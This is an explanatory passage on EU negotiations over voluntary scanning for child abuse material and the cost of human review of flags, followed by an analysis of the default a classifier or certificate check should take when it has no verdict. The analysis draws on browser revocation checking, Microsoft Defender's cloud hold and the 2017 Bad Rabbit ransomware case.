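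Talks on the permanent rules are stuck on who may be searched. *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins* (Rudl, 2026) reports that the sixth trilogue, a negotiation between Parliament, the Council and the Commission, ended on September 29 without agreement on private chats. According to the summary of the Council's record in *Chat Control 2* (Alexandersson, 2026), the Presidency had no mandate to accept Parliament's targeted orders for private messages. Some governments might accept limits on voluntary scanning, such as search plans and later checks, as long as these did not hinder or delay the scanning.

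*Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* describes a German diplomatic cable of November 18 that shows the governments also disagree among themselves. At least nine want voluntary scanning to cover known material, new material and grooming. Several would leave out grooming, and some would allow scanning only for known material. Parliament now wants searches for known material only, aimed at specific users and approved in advance.

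The governments' ambassadors met on December 2 to discuss a new mandate. Reuter reported on the meeting that afternoon but did not give its outcome, so it is unclear whether they approved a mandate. The next trilogue is due on December 8. If it fails, the new interim regulation will continue to apply until it expires in 2028.

### The institutions' reasons

The Council argues that voluntary scanning has helped identify and rescue victims. According to the German cable, the Commission's representative said that legal uncertainty keeps some companies from searching on a large scale across the EU. Markéta Gregorová, who negotiates for the Greens in Parliament, told Rudl that any text permitting mass surveillance would be unlawful and fail in court.

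These arguments are all about whom companies may search. They barely address who should check the results, and the Presidency's June list of open questions doesn't include human confirmation. Either side could accept a requirement for human confirmation without giving up its main position. The only relevant objection anyone has stated is the Council's wish to avoid delay.

### What mandatory review would cost

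Human review would add a short delay compared with the time police would then have to assess a report. Parliament wants national police to assess each report from the EU Centre within one month, and the Council wants two. For particularly complex cases, the proposed limits are three and six months. Giving companies 48 hours for their own check, as a New Mexico court recently gave Meta for reports from users, would add about 7% to the shortest of these periods, and reviewers can take urgent cases first.

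The institutions have published no estimate of the staff required. A rough estimate could be based on each reviewer checking 200 items a day on 220 days a year, or 44,000 items a year.

| Items to review | Number a year | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Google's flagged items in the EU, 2024 | 1,834 | Fewer than 1 |
| Items on which Meta acted, 2024 | 1.5 million | 34 |
| A billion images a day, with one false flag per 100,000 | about 4 million | about 90 |
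| A billion images a day, with one false flag per 1,000 | about 365 million | about 8,300 |

Large companies could easily afford the first three. The last would be very expensive, but more than 99.9% of those flags would be wrong, and without review they would all go to the EU Centre. In five hours, this classifier would produce as many flags as the number of reports Germany's federal police received from the American clearing house in all of 2024. Mandatory review would make the company pay to check its own false alarms, which would give it a reason to choose a better classifier or a stricter score threshold. A small company might give up voluntary scanning instead, and some abuse would then go unreported.

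Human review and unreviewed reports both expose private pictures to strangers. Without review, every harmless picture that the classifier flags leaves the company. Careful reviewers stop all but a few of these, but they have to look at them all to do so. Reviewing suspected grooming is more intrusive, because a reviewer may have to read a long private conversation to understand one message. Limiting searches to specific users, as Parliament wants, would reduce this exposure far more than any change to the review process.

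The case for mandatory review is weaker for known material, because few of these matches are wrong and each check shows another person a picture of a child's abuse. A company could instead check a random sample of matches, along with every match on an account that it plans to close or that shows signs of hijacking. Article 10(6)(d) of the May draft would allow this but wouldn't clearly require it.

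## What to do when the device is unsure or offline

A rule that a server or a person must decide works only if one of them answers. Sometimes neither does, because the phone is in a tunnel, the server is down or the server's own model gives an uncertain result. The software still has to do something with the file, payment or web page it is checking.

### Four ways to have no verdict

Designers often write one rule for a failed check, although at least four conditions can leave the device without a reliable verdict.

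| Condition | What is missing | First remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain score | A clear result, although the check ran | A stronger check |
| Unreachable server | The second opinion | Wait and try again |
| Crashed or disabled classifier | Any result at all | Restart it, or use a rule that needs no model |
| Outdated classifier | Information about anything recent | An update |

An uncertain score is still useful, since a file that scores 0.6 is more suspicious than most. If the classifier crashes, it returns no score, and software can easily treat a missing score as a clean result. In the phishing tests described earlier, Chrome let pages through because its model hadn't loaded. An outdated classifier is the hardest problem to notice because it keeps returning high-confidence scores, even for scams that began after it was trained.

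Payment terminals already separate such conditions through their default action codes.

### Fire exits and vaults

Engineers often say that a system should be fail-safe, meaning that it should fall back to whichever state does the least harm. When the power fails, a bank vault should stay locked because customers can wait for their money, but a fire exit should open because the people behind it may die. Both doors are fail-safe, so a designer can't tell from the term alone which one a classifier resembles.

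*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) recommends "fail-safe defaults", meaning that a system should refuse access unless it finds a reason to grant it. The paper argues that when such a system breaks, it refuses legitimate users, who complain, whereas a system that grants access unless it finds a reason to refuse will let everyone in, and this may go unnoticed. Most on-device classifiers are of the second kind, because they allow everything they don't flag.

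Slade (2006), in *Dictionary of Information Security*, gives the term almost the opposite meaning, with the overriding principle that the failure of one part should not stop the whole system. During an outage, an engineer following Slade would keep processing payments, while one following Saltzer and Schroeder would refuse them.

Saltzer and Schroeder, however, counted preventing an authorized person from using a system as a security violation, and they offered their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules. Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles* illustrates their default with an emergency exit, which keeps outsiders out of a shop but lets people inside leave. A phone, like that door, can need two different defaults.

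### A certificate check that failed open

For years, web browsers used a check that failed open. When a browser connects to a secure site, the site presents a certificate, a signed statement from a certificate authority that a particular cryptographic key belongs to the site's domain. Someone who steals the key can impersonate the site until the certificate expires, so the authority can revoke the certificate early. To check for revocation, the browser could download long lists of revoked certificates or ask the authority about a single one through the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP).

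Mozilla's *CA/Revocation Checking in Firefox* defines "hard fail" as rejecting a certificate whose revocation status the browser can't determine, and "soft fail" as accepting it. Mozilla preferred hard fail wherever possible. But browsers generally ignored network errors during online checks, for reasons Chrome engineer Adam Langley explained in *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (ImperialViolet, 2012).

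One reason was the sign-in page on hotel or airport Wi-Fi. The page often uses a secure connection, but the network blocks all other traffic, including requests to the certificate authority, until the guest signs in. A browser that required an answer from the authority would reject the page, and the guest could never get online. Langley also worried that if an authority's servers failed, every site that used its certificates would become unreachable.

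Soft fail solved both problems but removed most of the protection. To use a stolen key, an attacker usually has to intercept the victim's traffic, for example by controlling the Wi-Fi. That attacker can also block the request to the authority, in which case the browser registers a network error and accepts the revoked certificate. Langley compared the check to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash" because it worked almost all the time but failed when people needed it.

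The online check could work against an attacker near the website's server, because the victim's request to the authority takes another route. But Langley pointed out that such an attacker could obtain new certificates from other authorities.

Even on ordinary days, a successful check took a median of about 300 milliseconds and an average of nearly a second, and it revealed to the authority which sites people visited. Chrome's developers planned to turn the check off. In ImperialViolet's *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014), Langley still advised against turning it on, even though the Heartbleed bug had led many sites to replace their certificates.

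A press article that mtcannady (2014) reposted pointed out that hard fail would have let attackers take down large parts of the web by overwhelming the small number of servers that answered revocation checks, without attacking the sites themselves. *Reliable and Decentralized Certificate Revocation via DNS* (2025) later found that a single company, Akamai, delivered 62% of all revocation responses.

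### Lists on the device and permissions that expire

Chrome replaced the online check with a list of revoked certificates that Google sends to the browser in advance. An attacker can still block the updates, but has to keep blocking them from the moment of revocation, whereas an online check only has to be blocked during the attack. If a browser fetches updates every 12 hours and the authority revoked the certificate two weeks ago, the attacker must have blocked 28 updates in a row.

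Chrome's list includes about 35,000 of 4 million revocations, or 1%, according to Mozilla's *CRLite* (2025). Google leaves most out because most revocations are administrative. Mozilla replies that about half of all revocations have no stated reason, so nobody can reliably pick out the dangerous ones. Since version 137, desktop Firefox has used a compressed list of all revoked certificates in public certificate logs, which takes about 300 kilobytes of downloads a day. Mozilla has also prepared a rollout to Android phones.

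Keeping data fresher requires downloading more. In *Clubcards for the WebPKI*, Schanck (2025) estimated that updates every 6 hours would take 493 kilobytes per user per day, while updates every 48 hours, with less frequent full downloads, would take 150 kilobytes.

The Firefox design also distinguishes "not revoked" from "no data". A certificate issued after the list was compiled can't be on it, even if it has since been revoked. In tests with users of an early version of Firefox, the browser could answer 93% of checks from the list. Another 5% involved certificates that the list didn't cover, probably new or private ones, and 2% came from users who had no list, some of whom had disabled the updates. In these cases, Firefox could look for a signed status the site had sent with its certificate, then for a stored answer, and finally ask the authority online.

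That last resort is disappearing. According to Feisty Duck's *The Slow Death of OCSP*, the industry voted in August 2023 to make OCSP optional. *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* (Aas, 2025) announced that Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit certificate authority, had shut down its OCSP service, mainly for privacy reasons. At its peak, the service handled about 340 billion requests a month. Mozilla said it would switch off online checks for ordinary domain certificates in Firefox 142. These changes protect browsing history, but users who don't have a list lose a fallback.

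Certificates that expire quickly depend less on revocation. *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available* (McPherrin, 2026) describes optional certificates that last 160 hours, compared with 90 days for standard ones. With these certificates, a stolen key is useful for less than a week, even if every revocation check fails. According to Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*, industry rules will limit all certificates to 47 days from March 15, 2029.

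A revocation list identifies which certificates to refuse, so if the list is missing, everything gets through. An expiring certificate is a permission that lapses unless somebody renews it, which is closer to what Saltzer and Schroeder recommended. It also means that the site's server needs the connection, rather than the visitor's phone. A site with six-day certificates would go down if it couldn't renew them for a week, but its operator would notice.

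### Defender's ten seconds

Microsoft Defender Antivirus, which comes with Windows, judges most files with models and rules on the computer itself. According to Microsoft's *Turn on block at first sight*, when Defender encounters an unfamiliar file from the internet, it first checks the file's hash with Microsoft's servers. If they can't classify the file, Defender locks it, uploads a copy and waits for further analysis. Meanwhile, Windows tells the user that it is performing a "cloud security scan" (Microsoft, *What is a cloud security scan?*).

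According to Microsoft, the hold lasts 10 seconds by default, after which the file may run. Administrators can add up to 50 seconds, extending the hold to one minute. The setting is called "Configure extended cloud check" in Group Policy, a Windows tool for managing many computers, and "Cloud Extended Timeout" in Intune, Microsoft's online equivalent. Microsoft's guide to evaluating Defender uses the full 50 extra seconds, as does a US Defense Department baseline described in Tenable's *Microsoft Defender AV must enable extended cloud check*. An older Microsoft web gateway had an option to block files that took too long to scan instead of letting them through, according to Microsoft's *The Block files if scanning time exceeds (seconds) check box*.

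Waiting longer doesn't help if the device won't receive an answer. Microsoft's *Cloud-delivered protection* provides a test file and tells administrators to check their network connection if the file runs. Stopping Defender from sending samples also disables the hold, although the local checks continue.

Microsoft's *Detonating a bad rabbit* (2017) shows that a system can fail open on an uncertain score even when the connection works. At 11:17 on October 24, 2017, a Defender user in St. Petersburg downloaded what looked like a Flash update. It was new ransomware, which makes files unusable and demands payment. Defender locked the file and uploaded it, and within seconds a model on the server classified it as malware with a score of 81.6%. The service required 90% to block a file, so Defender let it run.

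Eight more people became victims while the servers ran a copy of the file on an isolated machine and recorded its behaviour. That behaviour raised the score to 90.7%, and at 11:31 Defender blocked the file on a tenth customer's computer.

A lower score threshold would have saved the first victim, but a longer timeout probably would not have, because the server had already replied. Microsoft's *Specify the cloud protection level* lists stricter settings, some of which may block more legitimate files. The strictest, "zero tolerance", blocks every unknown program. This suits a payroll computer that runs the same few programs every day, but would frustrate a software developer.

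### Between allowing and blocking

Helme writes in *Revocation is broken* that when the revocation servers are down, a browser can only refuse the certificate or take a risk. Designers of other systems usually have more options.

A device can hold the action and retry, as Defender does, if an answer will probably arrive soon and the person can wait for it. This could work for a photo backup, which can wait overnight, but not for a purchase while the customer is standing at the till.

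The device can also allow the action but limit the damage, as offline spending limits do for payment cards. On Windows, Controlled folder access stops unauthorized programs from changing files in protected folders, so mistakenly approved ransomware could run without changing the files there.

Allowing an action and reviewing it later works best if somebody can reverse the action. Microsoft's servers kept analysing the ransomware after Defender had released it. That analysis protected the tenth customer but came too late for the first nine.

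Asking the user makes sense if the user bears the risk and has information that the device lacks. For example, someone who has just written a program knows where it came from. But the victims in 2017 believed they were installing a Flash update, so they would probably have clicked "yes". Asking is also useless if the check is meant to restrict the user.

Finally, the device can fall back to a stricter local rule. Microsoft's *Smart App Control* describes a Windows feature that uses a Microsoft service to predict whether a program is likely to be safe. If the service can't make a prediction, Windows allows programs that have a signature backed by a trusted certificate authority and, by default, blocks those that don't. A signature doesn't prove that a program is harmless, but it does identify the publisher.

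### Choosing a default

The choice depends on what each mistake costs and whether anyone can undo it.

| Action | Cost of wrongly allowing | Cost of wrongly blocking | Harder to undo | Default without a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver a possible spam message | Low | Low to moderate | Neither | Allow, review later |
| Buy food during an outage | Low, if capped | High | Blocking | Allow with a cap |
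| Run an unknown program | High | Low | Allowing | Hold, then apply a stricter local rule |
| Send a large, urgent payment | High | High | Either | Hold and call a person |
| Report someone to the police | High | Usually a delay | Allowing | Don't report |

The third row shows why the four conditions need separate rules. Suppose running a malicious program costs €2,000 on average and blocking a harmless one costs €20 in lost time. As in the payment example, blocking has a lower expected cost when the chance that the program is malicious is above 20 / 2,020, or about 1%.

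If the server returns a score of 81.6%, as it did in 2017, and the score is calibrated, allowing the file costs €1,632 on average and blocking it costs €3.68. Defender's 90% threshold would minimise costs only if a wrongful block cost nine times as much as a missed infection. That ratio seems odd for a single computer, but Microsoft sets the default for all its customers, and a wrong verdict on a popular program could stop it on many computers at once. The raw score also may not have been a reliable probability.

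Suppose the server is unreachable and 0.5% of the files Defender holds are malicious. Allowing a file costs €10 on average, and blocking it costs €19.90. Holding it for a minute may be cheaper than either. If the wait costs €0.50, the server comes back with the right answer 80% of the time, and Defender allows the file otherwise, the average cost is €0.50 + 0.2 × €10 = €2.50. With the same costs, the device should block at a score of 81.6%, but when it can't reach the server, it should hold the file and then allow it if no answer comes.

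### Cutting the connection on purpose

These sums assume that outages are accidental. Once attackers learn that Defender allows files when it gets no answer, some will cause an outage deliberately. An employee who wants to run a forbidden program can turn off the Wi-Fi, and someone who controls the network can block the connection to Microsoft. If 10,000 held files get no answer and 0.5% are malicious, 50 of them are dangerous. If attackers add 100 malicious files, the share rises to 150 in 10,100, or about 1.5%. Allowing a file then costs €29.70 on average and blocking it costs €19.70, so blocking becomes the better default.

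Blocking files during an outage lets someone disrupt a company by overloading the server, without having to get a malicious program past Defender. With the original 10,000 files, the outage would block 9,950 harmless ones, at a cost of €199,000.

The designer must consider who can cause the failure and what that person would gain. A phone's owner can always switch on flight mode, so they can bypass a check meant to restrain them if it fails open. A competitor or vandal may be able to take down the server, so a shop whose check fails closed depends on that server's defences.

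An attacker gains less by disconnecting the device if the action needs the same connection as the check. Under Apple's plan, a phone in flight mode would have sent no voucher, but it couldn't have uploaded the photo either. A server can also refuse an upload that arrives without a voucher. For actions that work offline, the device has to rely on something it received earlier, such as a recent list or a permission with an expiry date.

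### Why accusations should wait

A blocked program can run an hour later, but nobody can take back a report once the police have acted on it. Delaying a report also does little harm, because the phone can keep the encrypted evidence and send it when the network returns.

Saltzer and Schroeder's principle concerns access to information, but it supports the same default. A report gives strangers access to somebody's private files, so the system should refuse that access until it has a positive reason to grant it, and a crashed model or a lost connection isn't such a reason. The principle also supports refusing a dangerous action, such as running an unknown program on a hospital's computers, because the person asking can usually wait and the patients can't protect themselves.

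A phone whose classifier has crashed can apply both defaults at once by holding a photo upload and not reporting its owner. A phone that calls an ambulance when its owner doesn't respond is an exception to the default against reporting, but that call is meant to help the owner.

Reporting people because their classifier is disabled could mostly flag innocent people, even if offenders are more likely to disable it. Suppose one phone owner in 10,000 is an offender, and the classifier isn't working for 20% of offenders and 2% of everyone else. Among a billion phone owners, that makes 20,000 offenders and about 20 million innocent people, so a report based on the missing classifier would be wrong 99.9% of the time. Without such reports, an offender who disables the classifier can keep the pictures on his phone undetected, although the service can still refuse to store them.
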